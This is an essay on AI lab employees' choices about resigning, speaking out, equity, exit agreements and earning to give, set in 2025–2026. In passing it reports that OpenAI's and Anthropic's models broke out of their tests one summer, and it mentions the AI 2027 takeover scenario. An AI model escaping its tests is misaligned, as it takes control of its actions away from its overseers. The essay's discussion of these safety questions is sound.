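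Steven Adler left OpenAI late in 2024 after four years of safety work but did not explain why in public until January 2025. He called the race to build AI that matches people "a very risky gamble". He thought competitors who cut corners would put pressure even on a lab that wanted to be responsible, and he asked the labs to be candid about the regulation they needed. His complaint was mostly about the race, so OpenAI could not have satisfied him by changing on its own. Waiting a few weeks did him little harm, and others who leave could use the time to get legal advice and decide what they want to achieve.

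### Whether lab staff should call for a stop

People can also speak out and keep their jobs. In *Safety researchers should take a public stance* (September 2025), Bagiński and Buteau argue that lab employees who would prefer an international ban on the most dangerous AI should say so publicly. Employees can do this without stopping work or asking their own company to stop alone. Bagiński and Buteau hope to make it common knowledge how many insiders want a ban, because governments are unlikely to agree on one while each assumes that nobody else is interested. They also want outsiders to praise employees who speak up, and to be deeply sceptical of the motives of those who join a lab and stay silent.

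In the comments, Nanda declined to do this. He thought a ban had no realistic chance politically and that other policies would do more good because they were more likely to happen. He also expected that a public statement from him would either go unnoticed or annoy people at Google DeepMind whose cooperation he needs. He asked readers to remember that someone who stays silent may simply disagree with them.

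Nate Soares replied to him at length. Soares is the president of MIRI and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book that argues for a worldwide halt. He thinks many politicians can't tell whether the danger is real. Lab staff often say AI is risky, but they rarely add that they wish someone would stop everybody, including their own company. Soares said several elected officials had remarked on this to him. He thinks even 12 respected people at one lab could make the view easier to discuss there, and eventually for the lab's leaders to express.

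Nanda doubted that a few more names would matter when Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most famous scientists in the field, had already spoken out and the labs' chief executives had not. He would have been shocked if more than 50 of the labs' thousands of employees were willing to call for a halt. Even if half the safety staff did, he thought, the other half would disagree, and politicians would just see experts arguing. The joint letter that more than 1,300 lab employees signed in July 2026 isn't a clear test of his prediction, because it asked for tools to slow AI development rather than for a halt.

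Nanda and Soares agreed more about speaking up inside the company. Nanda would rather write a memo for colleagues, or spread the most alarming examples of what current models do. Soares thought honest attempts of this kind were probably even better than public statements for a little-known researcher.

They also disagreed about interviews. Nanda explained that large companies let staff talk to journalists and podcasts on the understanding that they won't cause damaging headlines, so he avoids some topics. He accepted that listeners might draw wrong conclusions as a result, and thought this a real but acceptable drawback. Soares worried that the public hears safety researchers talk hopefully about their latest work and concludes that scientists have everything under control. If a lab stopped a researcher from giving interviews merely for saying in passing that the race was crazy, Soares would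 probably want the researcher to leave and publicly say why.

Nanda reasonably replied that in a company as large as Google, the people who approve interviews have almost nothing to do with how engineers train or secure a model, so their caution is weak evidence about whether safety staff can influence those decisions. Soares suggested that an employee who gets a warning from the press office ask senior managers whether they really want to forbid such remarks. The employee would learn something useful about the company whatever the answer.

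Nanda was most worried that senior managers would come to see safety researchers in general as troublemakers. He thought this had already happened to some extent, after several waves of departures from OpenAI and the board's attempt to remove Altman. If he's right, a public resignation makes work a little harder for safety staff at every lab, but not for the person who resigned.

Much of the disagreement arises because Soares wants governments to understand the danger, while Nanda wants particular managers to adopt particular safeguards. It's hard to do both, because the bluntness that gets a politician's attention may also make a manager lose patience. Nanda himself saw little reason for people to work at a lab if they think a ban is the most important goal.

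Other lab employees joined the discussion, and their views varied widely:

- Leo Gao of OpenAI repeated that racing to build superintelligence before anyone knows how to make it safe seemed really bad, and wished that people could coordinate not to. Nanda pointed out that someone who opposed a ban could agree with this.
- A colleague of Gao's opposed a ban or a pause but thought OpenAI's staff should feel free to call for one.
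- Another person at OpenAI felt good about accelerating AI and saw only a tiny chance of it killing or disempowering humanity in the next few decades. Even this person would support banning dangerous superintelligence in advance.
- Someone who does capabilities work at Anthropic thought a global moratorium lasting decades would be much better than the present course. This person still considered the job good on balance, because it gave Anthropic more influence, but would probably quit if many people at other labs felt the same way.

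The last of these best supports Bagiński and Buteau. This employee's decision depends on what people at rival labs privately think, which the employee can learn only if those people speak. Each company may have similar employees, all waiting for evidence that the others exist.

A year later, the response to Coxon gave some evidence about how risky it is to speak out. Hubinger and Marks said alarming things about their current employer to a huge audience. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written two days before Coxon's post that racing ahead at all costs seemed absurd to anyone who took the stakes seriously. But none of these people was junior, and as far as outsiders know, none was defying an instruction.

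An engineer with less standing may face more risk. OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive, after she objected to a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT. The company said it fired her for discriminating against a male employee and that her objections had nothing to do with it. She called the accusation "absolutely false". Outsiders and most of her former colleagues can't tell who is right, but some of those colleagues may have become more careful anyway. Another commenter, who had worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, remembered being afraid to speak in public even when they hardly cared about keeping the job. Looking back, they often couldn't find anything concrete that had been worth fearing.

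This commenter suggested that employees test such a fear by finding something worth saying that no company could decently fire them for, so that even being fired would expose the company. Someone who can afford to lose the job can then say it. It has to be an opinion or public information, not a company secret. Mint reports that OpenAI recently dismissed three researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information.

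### What anyone can measure

Attention is the easiest effect to measure. Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Huamani, although that figure probably counts views, including repeat views and those of people who scrolled past. Hundreds of observers responded, as did politicians. Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, and Representative Lori Trahan said it was time for Congress to act.

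It is much harder to say what would have happened without the resignation. Sanders had already called for AI safeguards, and Trahan had recently introduced a bill of her own, so Coxon may have given them an occasion to repeat what they already thought. To find out whether the resignation changed anything, a researcher could look for legislators who changed their position afterwards, or for hearings whose organisers cite the resignation as their reason.

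Opinion polls also can't isolate the effect of Coxon's post. If support for a pause had risen by five points between August and October 2026, the post would be only one possible cause. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had broken out of their tests that summer, and on the day Coxon posted, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved a famous mathematics problem. A survey experiment could do better by showing the post to a random half of respondents and comparing their answers with those of the other half. But it would measure only the immediate effect on people who read the post attentively, not whether they still cared when they next voted.

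The effect on companies is just as unclear. After Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, OpenAI had to reassure the public about safety, according to the headline of Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). Reassurances are easy to give, so a change in what the company does would be better evidence of an effect, especially if it matched something the leaver had asked for. Even then, the other pressures on the labs in 2026 could have caused the change.

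Nobody can observe the private effects of speaking out, which could easily be larger than the visible ones. A resignation might persuade a graduate student not to apply to a lab, or a colleague to raise an objection sooner. It might equally convince a manager to stop hiring people who worry about extinction.

### The resignation as a cliché

Robinson began his essay by admitting that his message had become "something of a cliché", and counted himself among the many former colleagues who had spoken out. When Caitlin Kalinowski resigned from OpenAI amid controversy over its Pentagon deal, Gizmodo likewise wrote that the news probably wouldn't shock its readers. After a later departure, it compared leading safety at OpenAI to drumming for Spinal Tap, the fictional rock band that keeps losing its drummers. Gizmodo's list of exits starts with Leike in 2024.

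The public has good reason to react less to each new public resignation. The first few showed that some well-informed people were frightened enough to leave, and another with the same message mostly confirms that. Former colleagues also read each other's work and talk to each other, so their judgments aren't independent.

But Coxon's post came late in this series and still spread very widely, probably in part because he left Anthropic. Nolan notes that most earlier public criticism targeted OpenAI, and that Anthropic had long presented itself as the lab most concerned with safety. A resignation from Anthropic was therefore more surprising and more informative. The confirmation from current staff was also new.

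A pretraining engineer who now resigns publicly after four months and repeats Coxon's message will probably reach a small fraction of his audience. Someone who ran a lab's incident reviews for three years and can lawfully describe how managers overruled them has much more to add, even if far fewer people read their account, because a regulator or journalist can follow it up. An engineer with nothing new to report may do better to leave quietly, or to stay for a while and ask an awkward question at the next company meeting.

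## Counting the money: equity, exit agreements and savings

An engineer who resigns from a frontier lab gives up pay, and one who criticises the lab in public may worry about losing shares as well. To work out what they could lose, they need to know which shares they already own, when they can sell them, and what they have agreed to in writing.

### Salary and equity

Salaries at the labs are high even without shares. OpenAI advertises more than $500,000 a year for some technical roles, according to Mint's *How a job at OpenAI became the greatest lottery ticket*. In 2024 Anthropic offered $140,000 to $190,000 for someone to manage calendars and expense claims. It also promised equity as a major part of the pay, The Business Times reports in *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*.

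Equity usually comes in one of two forms. A stock option is the right to buy a share at a price the company sets when it grants the option. A restricted stock unit, or RSU, is a promise of a share. If the share price rises from $1.30 to $83, an option to buy at $1.30 is worth $81.70. If the share price falls to $1, the option is worthless but the RSU is still worth $1.

Employees don't own stock options or restricted stock units (RSUs) until they vest. Start-ups have traditionally used a one-year cliff, which means that the first quarter of the grant vests all at once after a year (Carta's *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*). Anthropic's chief financial officer received 14 million options on these terms in 2024, and the rest vest monthly over the following three years (Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*). Most of Anthropic's RSUs vested only if staff completed their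 service, usually over four years, and the company went public (NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*). Anyone leaving a lab that is still private should check for a similar clause, because they could complete the years of work and still own none of the stock.

Vested shares in a private company are also hard to sell. Staff mostly have to wait for a tender offer, in which the company, or investors it brings in, will buy some of their shares at a set price.

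### Current terms at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI has made it easier for new staff to leave with equity. It cut its vesting cliff, the time employees must work before receiving their first shares, from twelve months to six in April 2025, and told staff that December that it was dropping the cliff, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). Nusca (2025) relayed in *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* that the purpose was to let new employees take risks without fearing dismissal before their first shares arrived. Carta attributed the change to competition for researchers, since failing to hire a good one now costs a lab more than letting someone leave with a large sum after six months.

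Selling the shares takes longer. OpenAI made staff wait two years before selling, so the October 2025 tender offer was the first chance for many who had joined after ChatGPT's release. More than 600 current and former employees sold $6.6 billion of shares, and about 75 of them reached the limit of $30 million each. In August 2026 OpenAI itself bought about $7 billion more at an $852 billion valuation, according to 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026). Former staff could sell in that round too, but nobody who leaves now can count on another one. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported on 1 December that the company had delayed its public listing and lowered the valuation it was seeking from investors.

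Anthropic had a six-month cliff when Coxon left in September 2026. The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month* reported that the company's May 2025 buyback was open only to people with at least two years' service, who could sell up to a fifth of their shares, with a limit of $2 million. A larger tender offer followed in April 2026 at $25.91 a share, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. Some staff seem to have held back in the hope of a better price after the listing. Anthropic went public seven months later at $83 a share, more than three times the tender price.

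By the end of September, Anthropic's option holders had paper gains of $119 billion, of which about $73 billion had vested. The company hasn't disclosed how these gains are divided among its staff, and outside estimates are hard to compare. Hill, a marketplace for private shares, estimates that about 5,100 of the 5,300 employees hold more than $1 million each, according to Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall*. The research firm Sacra, which counts only vested equity, estimates that about 2,800 current and former employees have at least $1 million. Reuters couldn't verify either firm's model.

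None of this is cash yet. The shares closed at $97.17 on the first day and fell below $83 within a week, according to the German market report *Anthropic Aktie*. Most staff also can't sell most of their shares yet. They could sell 10 percent on the first day and can sell another 35 percent after the annual results early in 2027. After that, according to Mint's *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*, they have to use plans that fix the number of shares, the price and the date in advance, and many must wait 60 days before the first sale. Mint describes this as a rule for employees, so anyone about to resign may want to ask whether it will still apply to them.

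### What leaving costs

Suppose an engineer joins a lab with a $2.4 million grant that vests evenly over four years, or $50,000 a month, with a six-month cliff. If she leaves at month 4, she forfeits all of it. If she leaves at month 18, she keeps $900,000 and forfeits $1.5 million.

The $1.5 million is pay for 30 months of work that she won't do, so she should compare it with what she could earn and achieve elsewhere in that time. If she leaves at month 4, she also loses $200,000 for work she has already done. Without a cliff, as at OpenAI now, she would keep that money.

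Someone close to a cliff therefore has a strong reason to wait for it. At month 4, two more months of work bring in $300,000 of shares, three times the normal rate. At month 5, one more month brings in the same amount. An engineer who thinks her work makes a catastrophe slightly more likely would also see the delay as a risk to other people, but the delay is short and has a known end.

A rising share price can keep people at a company for much longer. The company usually fixes the number of shares when it makes the grant, so if the price goes up tenfold, the engineer in the example earns $500,000 a month in shares instead of $50,000. This has happened at Anthropic, where an employee who received options on $1 million of stock in 2024 would now have about $66 million on average once the options vest, according to Weinberg's *New York Times* analysis, *Anthropic's IPO turns tech researchers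 into overnight millionaires*. Spread over four years, that is nearly $1.4 million a month, and someone who joined in late 2024 would keep vesting until late 2028.

80,000 Hours says that some people at the labs stay longer than they think they should, and calls the pay "golden handcuffs". But wealth can also make leaving easier, because someone with $20 million in vested shares needs the next million much less than a new colleague does. Ynetnews reports that Andrew Tulloch decided to leave Meta less than a year after joining on a package reportedly worth as much as $1.5 billion, though he may have had better offers.

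To separate the money from her other reasons for staying, an engineer can imagine that she left last month and the lab is now offering to rehire her at her current pay, with the same shares still to vest. If she would refuse, she is probably staying out of habit or because quitting feels like a loss. If she would accept only because of the shares, she knows she is staying for them.

### How long savings last

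To work out their runway, a person divides after-tax savings by monthly spending. Someone with $400,000 who spends $9,000 a month can live for about 44 months without a salary. Small changes in circumstances affect this a lot, as these invented cases show:

| Situation | Monthly draw on savings | $400,000 lasts |
|---|---|---|
| No income | $9,000 | 44 months |
| Also buys health insurance for a family at $2,000 a month | $11,000 | 36 months |
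| Supports a partner and children, spending $14,000 in all | $14,000 | 29 months |
| Spends $9,000 but takes a job that pays $5,000 after tax | $4,000 | 100 months |

The last case matters most for people who plan to join a non-profit. They need only enough savings to cover the gap between their spending and a smaller salary, not enough to live without work.

Shares that a person can't sell add nothing to runway. An engineer with $2 million of vested Anthropic shares could sell $200,000 worth on the first trading day. If tax took 40 percent, she would have $120,000 left, enough for about 13 months at $9,000 a month. The same holding in a private company might give her nothing for a year or more. Options can shorten her runway, because many companies give people who leave only about 90 days to exercise them. Buying 50,000 shares at $1.30 costs $65,000, and in the United States she may also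 owe income tax on the difference between that price and the current value, even if she can't sell shares to pay it.

Savings can also shrink at a bad moment. Many lab employees own shares in other technology companies. A 30 percent fall in those shares could reduce $400,000 to $280,000 and the 44 months to 31, probably just as AI employers stopped hiring and donors had less to give to non-profits.

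Some constraints on leaving have little to do with savings. In the United States, a person on an H-1B work visa generally has at most 60 days after a job ends to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. That makes it very hard to resign before deciding what to do next, as Rosie Campbell did, or to spend a year founding an institute. American employees also tend to get health insurance through their employer. Most can keep the same cover for up to 18 months after leaving, but they have to pay the whole premium, which is a serious concern for someone with a sick child. A single British citizen in London with the same savings has neither problem, so whether colleagues resign is an unreliable measure of their courage.

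### Daniel Kokotajlo

Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 and worked on forecasting and governance. He resigned in April 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly as its systems approached human-level intelligence. OpenAI asked him to sign an exit agreement with a non-disparagement clause, which would have forbidden him to criticise the company for the rest of his life or to tell anyone that the clause existed.

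Companies often offer a leaver extra money in return for such a promise. OpenAI's documents went further and allowed the company to cancel vested equity if the leaver refused to sign. Kokotajlo's equity was worth about $1.7 million, according to the *New York Times*. He said it made up at least 85 percent of his family's net worth, so without it they would have had roughly $300,000. He discussed it with his wife and refused to sign.

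Kelsey Piper reported on the agreements in Vox on 17 May 2024, the same week that Sutskever and Leike left. Altman replied the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and wouldn't do so over a refusal to sign. He said he hadn't known about the clause and was embarrassed by it. Vox then reported that company documents he had signed allowed OpenAI to cancel equity. Within a week, OpenAI told former employees that they would keep their vested equity whether or not they had signed, and Kokotajlo kept his shares. The company also released most former employees from the promise not to criticise it.

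He hadn't known it would end this way, and his refusal might well have stayed private if a journalist hadn't obtained the documents. His case made the story easy to understand because it showed how much money someone could lose by keeping the right to criticise an employer. The reversal also freed people who had signed and couldn't say so. Two months later, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its own severance agreements had contained non-disparagement clauses, and it released the people bound by them.

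In June 2024 Kokotajlo helped organise an open letter in which 13 current and former lab employees asked the companies to stop using such agreements to prevent criticism about risk. He then founded the AI Futures Project and led the writing of *AI 2027* (2025), a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent within a few years. In one of its two endings, AI kills nearly everyone. The leading company is a fictional one called OpenBrain. If he had promised never to disparage OpenAI, he would have needed a lawyer's advice before publishing the scenario.

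Kokotajlo's later influence is a good argument for refusing to sign, but someone with debts or a family to support on one income could reasonably have signed. An engineer can avoid some of the problem by reading the equity documents before joining, when it is easiest to ask for changes or turn the job down. 80,000 Hours thinks a lab could still find ways to pressure people not to act against its interests after they leave.

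### Confidentiality after leaving

An engineer who signs nothing when leaving still has to keep the company's secrets. Employees normally sign a confidentiality agreement when they join, and it continues after the job ends. Trade-secret law also covers much of the same information, such as a model's design, its training methods and unreleased results.

A non-disparagement clause restricts more than a confidentiality agreement does, because it also covers opinions and public facts. A former engineer who has signed only a confidentiality agreement can say that her old employer is reckless, explain why in general terms, and point to the company's own published reports. She generally can't reveal that its next model failed a particular test, though such details would make her warning much more informative. Whistleblower laws allow some disclosures to the authorities, but she should see a lawyer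 before relying on them.

A few precautions take little effort. Before she resigns, she should get copies of everything she has signed, but she should not take company documents. If the exit papers come with a short deadline, she should ask for more time, and she should also ask what she would receive for signing that she doesn't already own. California refuses to enforce almost all agreements not to work for a rival, but British courts will enforce reasonable ones, so someone at Google DeepMind in London might have to wait months before joining a competitor.

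### Whether equity biases judgement

Unvested shares reward an employee for staying. Vested shares give her little reason to stay, since she keeps them if she leaves, but while she holds them she loses money when the company's value falls. That risk could affect how she judges a risky model or whether she supports a costly delay.

When Carlsmith announced that he was joining Anthropic, a reader asked why he felt comfortable taking equity at all. The reader thought someone in a job like his should, as a basic precaution, make sure he wouldn't lose a huge sum if he concluded that further training was unsafe. The reader added that people who influence risk assessments should ideally sell their shares in other AI companies too, though this matters less because one employee has much less effect on the value of those shares.

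An Anthropic employee who holds equity said it hardly affected his decisions. He couldn't remember ever thinking about his shares when he argued internally for things that would cost the company money. He did think he was biased by his colleagues' opinions, his secure, high-status job, and his reluctance to hurt people's feelings. Someone else pointed out that people aren't aware of everything that influences them, so not noticing a bias is poor evidence that it isn't there. The employee accepted that outsiders had good reason to doubt him.

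An experiment supports the doubters. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues gave students the same documents from a lawsuit over a road accident, assigned them to the plaintiff or the defendant, and offered them money for correctly predicting what a judge had awarded. The plaintiffs still predicted considerably higher awards than the defendants did. The gap was much smaller when students learned which side they were on only after reading. The stakes were tiny compared with lab equity, and predicting an award is much simpler than judging a new model. But the experiment suggests that people can be sincere and still read the evidence in their own favour. That is a reason to write down one's views before accepting the shares, as Carlsmith had done at length.

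An employee's conflict of interest grows with their influence. Suppose two employees each hold $5 million in shares, and a safety delay would cut the share price by 10 percent, costing each of them $500,000. Speaking up costs a junior engineer $5,000 in expectation if his support makes the delay 1 percentage point more likely, and costs the head of testing $250,000 if hers makes it 50 points more likely. People don't make this calculation explicitly, but it helps explain why critics worry most about leaders and those who assess risk. Promising the shares to charity helps less than it might seem, because a donor also wants the price to stay high.

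Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real, but gave several reasons for keeping the equity. He could donate some of it. It would also give him security, help his family, let him fund his own projects and make it easier to leave a job later. He acknowledged that some of these reasons were self-interested. He also noted that refusing equity wouldn't remove every financial pressure, since employees on a cash salary may also avoid annoying their employer.

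He was less sure what the general rule should be. A lab could remove much of the problem by paying everyone in cash, or by paying its safety staff in cash at the same total level, but only the company can make that change. If safety researchers instead had to refuse their shares, they would earn far less than colleagues who make the models more powerful, and some good researchers would choose capabilities work. This is a strong objection to expecting everyone to give up their shares, but a much weaker one for the few people whose judgement the public has to trust.

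Readers also disagreed about whether a warning is more credible when the speaker holds equity and so could lose money by giving it. One thought equity helped mainly inside the company, where an employee can tell colleagues that a delay will hurt her shares as well as theirs. This reader thought it better to own no equity when warning outsiders, who often suspect that talk of doom is marketing.

Carlsmith decided to accept the equity for now, keep his spending low enough that he could comfortably leave or see the shares lose value, and reconsider as he learned more about the job. The weakness of this plan is that he will already have a conflict of interest when he reconsiders, and it may have grown. Anthropic's shares were worth $17.66 at the end of 2025, shortly after he joined, and $83 at the listing, so giving them up now would cost nearly five times as much. Employees who want to limit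 the conflict's effect could commit in advance to selling as soon as the rules allow. Anthropic's preset trading plans, which most staff find inconvenient, suit this purpose quite well because nobody can easily change one after reading an alarming internal report.

### Pay for work that people think is immoral

Some critics see the high pay as a warning sign, since employers may have to pay more for work that people think is wrong. Schneider, Brun and Weber tested this idea with surveys, laboratory experiments and official labour-market data in *Sorting and Wage Premiums in Immoral Work* (2020). In the official data, jobs that people regarded as immoral paid more. That could have other causes, but the experiments, in which the researchers controlled the work, also produced a premium. Participants who least minded acting immorally were more likely to end up in the immoral jobs.

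The wage result doesn't carry over well to frontier labs. Such a premium arises because many suitable workers find the job morally objectionable, but plenty of people at the labs think their work is good for the world. The labs also have other reasons to pay a lot, such as a shortage of experienced researchers and plenty of money from investors. Much of the wealth at Anthropic can't have been compensation for moral discomfort, because nobody knew in 2024 that the shares would rise so far. Weinberg notes that the company had only about $41 million in sales the year before. A better test would compare what equally skilled engineers are offered for capabilities work and for less controversial jobs at companies with similar prospects.

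The result about who takes the jobs is more relevant, because it adds some evidence that when worried engineers stay away, a lab is left with staff who worry less about the risk. Campaigners who want to make lab jobs shameful should weigh that against any slowdown the higher pay causes.

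## Staying at the lab in order to donate

An engineer whose shares have become very valuable can keep the job and give much of the money to people who work on AI safety. This is called earning to give, and it became popular in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out which uses of money and time do the most good. An engineer can do only one person's safety work, but may earn enough to pay several other people to do it.

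People who earn to give usually choose jobs they think do little harm. A capabilities engineer who fears a catastrophe can't assume their job is one of these. The donations have to make up for whatever the job adds to the risk and for the safety work the engineer could have done instead.

### Anthropic's match

When an employee donates vested shares to charity, Anthropic may donate more shares of its own. One employee said in 2025 that relatively early staff got a 3:1 match on up to half of their equity, and later staff a 1:1 match on up to a quarter. Documents Anthropic filed before its listing confirm both ratios, according to Canelakes's *'Voluntary, revocable'* (2026). The 1:1 match applies to anyone whose offer letter came on or after 17 May 2024, according to Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret*. The limits of a half and a quarter come from the employee's account,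 though Anthropic's job advertisements were already offering 3:1 on up to half in 2022.

A donation of 1,000 shares is worth $88,000 at $88 a share, roughly the price in late November 2026. With a 1:1 match the charity gets $176,000, and with a 3:1 match it gets $352,000. Anthropic matches donations in non-voting shares, so if the price falls before the charity sells, both the gift and the match lose value.

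An employee can give the shares to a donor-advised fund, an account for charitable giving. The donor gets any tax deduction immediately and can't take the money back, but can wait years before recommending which charities should receive it, because these funds have no annual payout requirement.

Some promises to give are firmer than others. The employee who described the match said he had made a legally binding pledge of half his equity. Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised 80 percent of theirs, worth $112 billion at the listing price, but the company's prospectus calls these promises "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

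The binding pledge also limits how the money can be used, because it commits the shares to charities, which in the United States can't support candidates and can do only limited lobbying. The employee later thought his pledge might have been a mistake, because political giving could be worth more than the tax savings and the match combined. An engineer who thinks new laws are the best hope should consider this before signing.

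### What a donation pays for

AVERI, Brundage's auditing institute, budgeted about $464,000 per person per year. At that price, donations pay for this many years of one person's work:

| Donated shares | No match | 1:1 match | 3:1 match |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| $1 million | 2.2 | 4.3 | 8.6 |
| $10 million | 22 | 43 | 86 |

Some safety work is much cheaper. The fellowship that Matthew Khoriaty took instead of a job at Amazon paid roughly $65,000, so $1 million would cover about 15 such stipends. But the stipend doesn't cover supervision or computing power, and a new fellow usually produces less than an experienced researcher.

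Suppose an engineer donates $1 million of unmatched shares every year, enough to fund 2.2 staff-years of safety work. If she left, she would supply one staff-year herself, so staying is better only if her work at the lab does less harm each year than 1.2 staff-years of safety work would undo. If half of her money went to projects another donor would have funded anyway, that margin would almost disappear. With a 3:1 match on the whole amount, the margin would be 7.6 staff-years.

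The comparison assumes a safety group could afford to hire her and wouldn't otherwise have found anyone as good. If the group is short of money, hiring her may mean turning someone else away, and then her donation looks better.

### What lab staff have given

About half of Anthropic's employees take part in the match. TechCrunch estimated when the company went public that they had pledged about $23 billion of stock, which the company would match with roughly $53 billion, according to Canelakes. That is an average match of 2.3 to 1, which implies that about two thirds of the pledged stock belongs to people on the older 3:1 terms. By comparison, Coefficient Giving has directed just over $8 billion to all its causes since 2014, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*.

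Employees have actually donated much less. In August 2026 staff donated shares that Anthropic later matched with about 28 million of its own, worth $2 billion. Staff therefore gave between roughly $670 million (about 9 million shares), if Anthropic matched every donor 3:1, and $2 billion, if it matched every donor 1:1.

There seems to be no public figure for how much of this has reached working charities. A gift to a donor-advised fund counts as a donation on the day the shares arrive, even if no researcher gets any of it for five years.

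Most of the recipients are also undisclosed. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* predicted that AI safety groups would benefit, along with political campaigns and charities that supply malaria medicines and bed nets. By March 2026, Transformer had counted $401,250 in donations from Anthropic staff to four politicians' campaigns. The US Treasury secretary has said that at least one co-founder also plans to give to Trump Accounts, an American savings programme for children. So an engineer can't assume that colleagues' donations will go to safety work, and anyone who wants credit for earning to give should be able to say where the money went.

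OpenAI's staff have had fewer chances to give. The company ran donation rounds in 2021 and 2022. Storyboard18's *OpenAI employees can finally donate equity to charity after 18-month delay* (2025) reports that it opened another in November 2025, after a delay of about 18 months that frustrated employees. Staff had only a short time to decide how much to donate.

### Money that depends on the race

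Lab shares rise when investors expect the lab to build more powerful AI and sell it widely, which is what the donor fears. If governments stopped the race, the shares would probably collapse, along with any donations the engineer had not yet made. Funding a campaign for a ban therefore puts her own future donations at risk.

Some philanthropists would see an advantage in holding lab shares, because they provide the most money for safety if AI advances quickly, when safety work may be most urgent. They call this strategy mission hedging. A foundation that fights climate change, for example, might hold oil shares so that it has more to spend if the world burns more oil.

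Mission hedging is a decent argument for owning the shares but not for working at the lab. Now that Anthropic is listed, anyone with a brokerage account can buy them, including people who have left. By staying, the engineer adds her work, and mission hedging doesn't make that work any safer.

### Money that arrives late

Many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027. If one of them donates in May 2027 and takes six months to choose a recipient, and the recipient takes another six months to hire a researcher, the researcher starts in May 2028. That delay may be fine for an engineer who expects very powerful AI in the 2040s, but an engineer who expects it in 2028 would consider the donation close to useless.

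Donors may also take much longer than six months. David Callahan, who edits Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that very rich people tend to give modestly at first, partly because they are busy. Adam Nash, who runs Daffy, expects AI workers to give faster because they can already see what AI is doing. Daffy provides donor-advised funds to Anthropic's staff, so he has an interest in making this prediction, though the August donations lend it some support.

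Donors reply that waiting has paid very well. Anthropic staff who kept their shares in the April 2026 tender offer had more than three times as much to give at the listing. The employee who described the match said that many colleagues with similar aims had used money from earlier sales to exercise more options, expecting to multiply their later donations. They were right about the price, but a group that couldn't hire a researcher in 2025 can't recover that year of work. Further gains of this size are also much less likely, since a tenfold rise from $88 a share would value Anthropic at about $15 trillion.

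A donor may also never give the large sum they promised. Sam Bankman-Fried, the most famous person to earn to give, promised money to many non-profits before FTX, the exchange he founded, collapsed. Jeff Kaufman, who leads a team at SecureBio, points out that Anthropic's employees earned their equity legitimately, so unlike some FTX grantees, recipients wouldn't have to return donations if the AI industry crashed. A crash could still wipe out donations that people had promised but not made.

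### Recipients' independence

Safety groups may be slower to criticise a company if its employees fund them. Holden Karnofsky, who led the latest rewrite of Anthropic's safety policy, has acknowledged that the company's staff could become a major source of donations for the kinds of non-profits that might review its work. The policy requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in Anthropic, but a group that owns no shares can meet that requirement and still know that a harsh report would upset its donors.

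Organisations deal with this differently, as Transformer found when it looked at their policies:

- METR refuses money from AI companies, their executives and the people it works with directly on major decisions about risk. It says that it is usually stricter than this in practice and has turned down donations to protect its impartiality.
- Epoch AI accepts money from large AI labs.
- The Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and MIRI had no published policy on donations from lab employees.
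- The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes Transformer, doesn't accept personal donations from employees of frontier labs.

Donors can affect the field without pressing any recipient to keep quiet. Sarah Wolfolds, who studies non-profits at Cornell, says in The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* that non-profits tend to shift their programmes "toward where the money is". If lab employees like technical research and dislike protest groups, their donations will go to researchers rather than protesters, even if nobody threatens to withdraw a grant. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US has accused Coefficient Giving of serving Anthropic's interests and refusing to fund her group for that reason. Coefficient's main funders were early investors in Anthropic, although they reportedly moved their stake into a non-profit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally.

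The critics are mostly making predictions. None of them shows that a particular group softened a finding after a gift from a lab employee, though such a case would be hard to detect from outside. But the gifts can damage public trust even if no finding is softened, because a reader who learns that Anthropic's staff paid for a favourable report on Anthropic will reasonably discount it.

Donors can reduce the problem by giving through a pooled fund whose managers choose the recipients. Coefficient runs such funds for people who want to give more than $250,000 a year, and Longview Philanthropy offers a similar service. The recipient then depends less on any one employee, but a few fund managers decide what the whole field works on. Coefficient has said that it controls too large a share of AI safety funding and wants more donors to correct its blind spots. A donor can instead choose groups that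 don't judge her employer, or give several years of funding at once so that the recipient doesn't have to worry about renewal.

### Whether safety groups can use the money

Donations help most when an organisation is short of money, and METR and AVERI differed on this in 2026. The question is more pressing because Anthropic's staff have pledged so much stock. If 1 percent of that stock and the matching stock went to safety groups, they would have about $760 million, enough for some 1,600 staff-years at AVERI's cost per staff-year. Olson's count found only 373 full-time safety staff at four of the largest AI companies. The field couldn't quickly find enough good people to do 1,600 staff-years of work, let alone people to manage them.

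A charity can use money to prepare for a surge in donations. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households by mobile phone, has raised investment to secure many more phones in case donations surge. A research group would need experienced managers, who are much harder to hire in advance.

Kaufman argued in December 2025 that if a lot of money is about to reach the charities a donor cares about, a dollar given before it arrives is worth more than one given afterward. This is a strong reason to give early, and it weakens the case for staying at a lab to earn more to give later. By 2028, colleagues may be giving billions to the same few projects that an engineer would support with an extra million.

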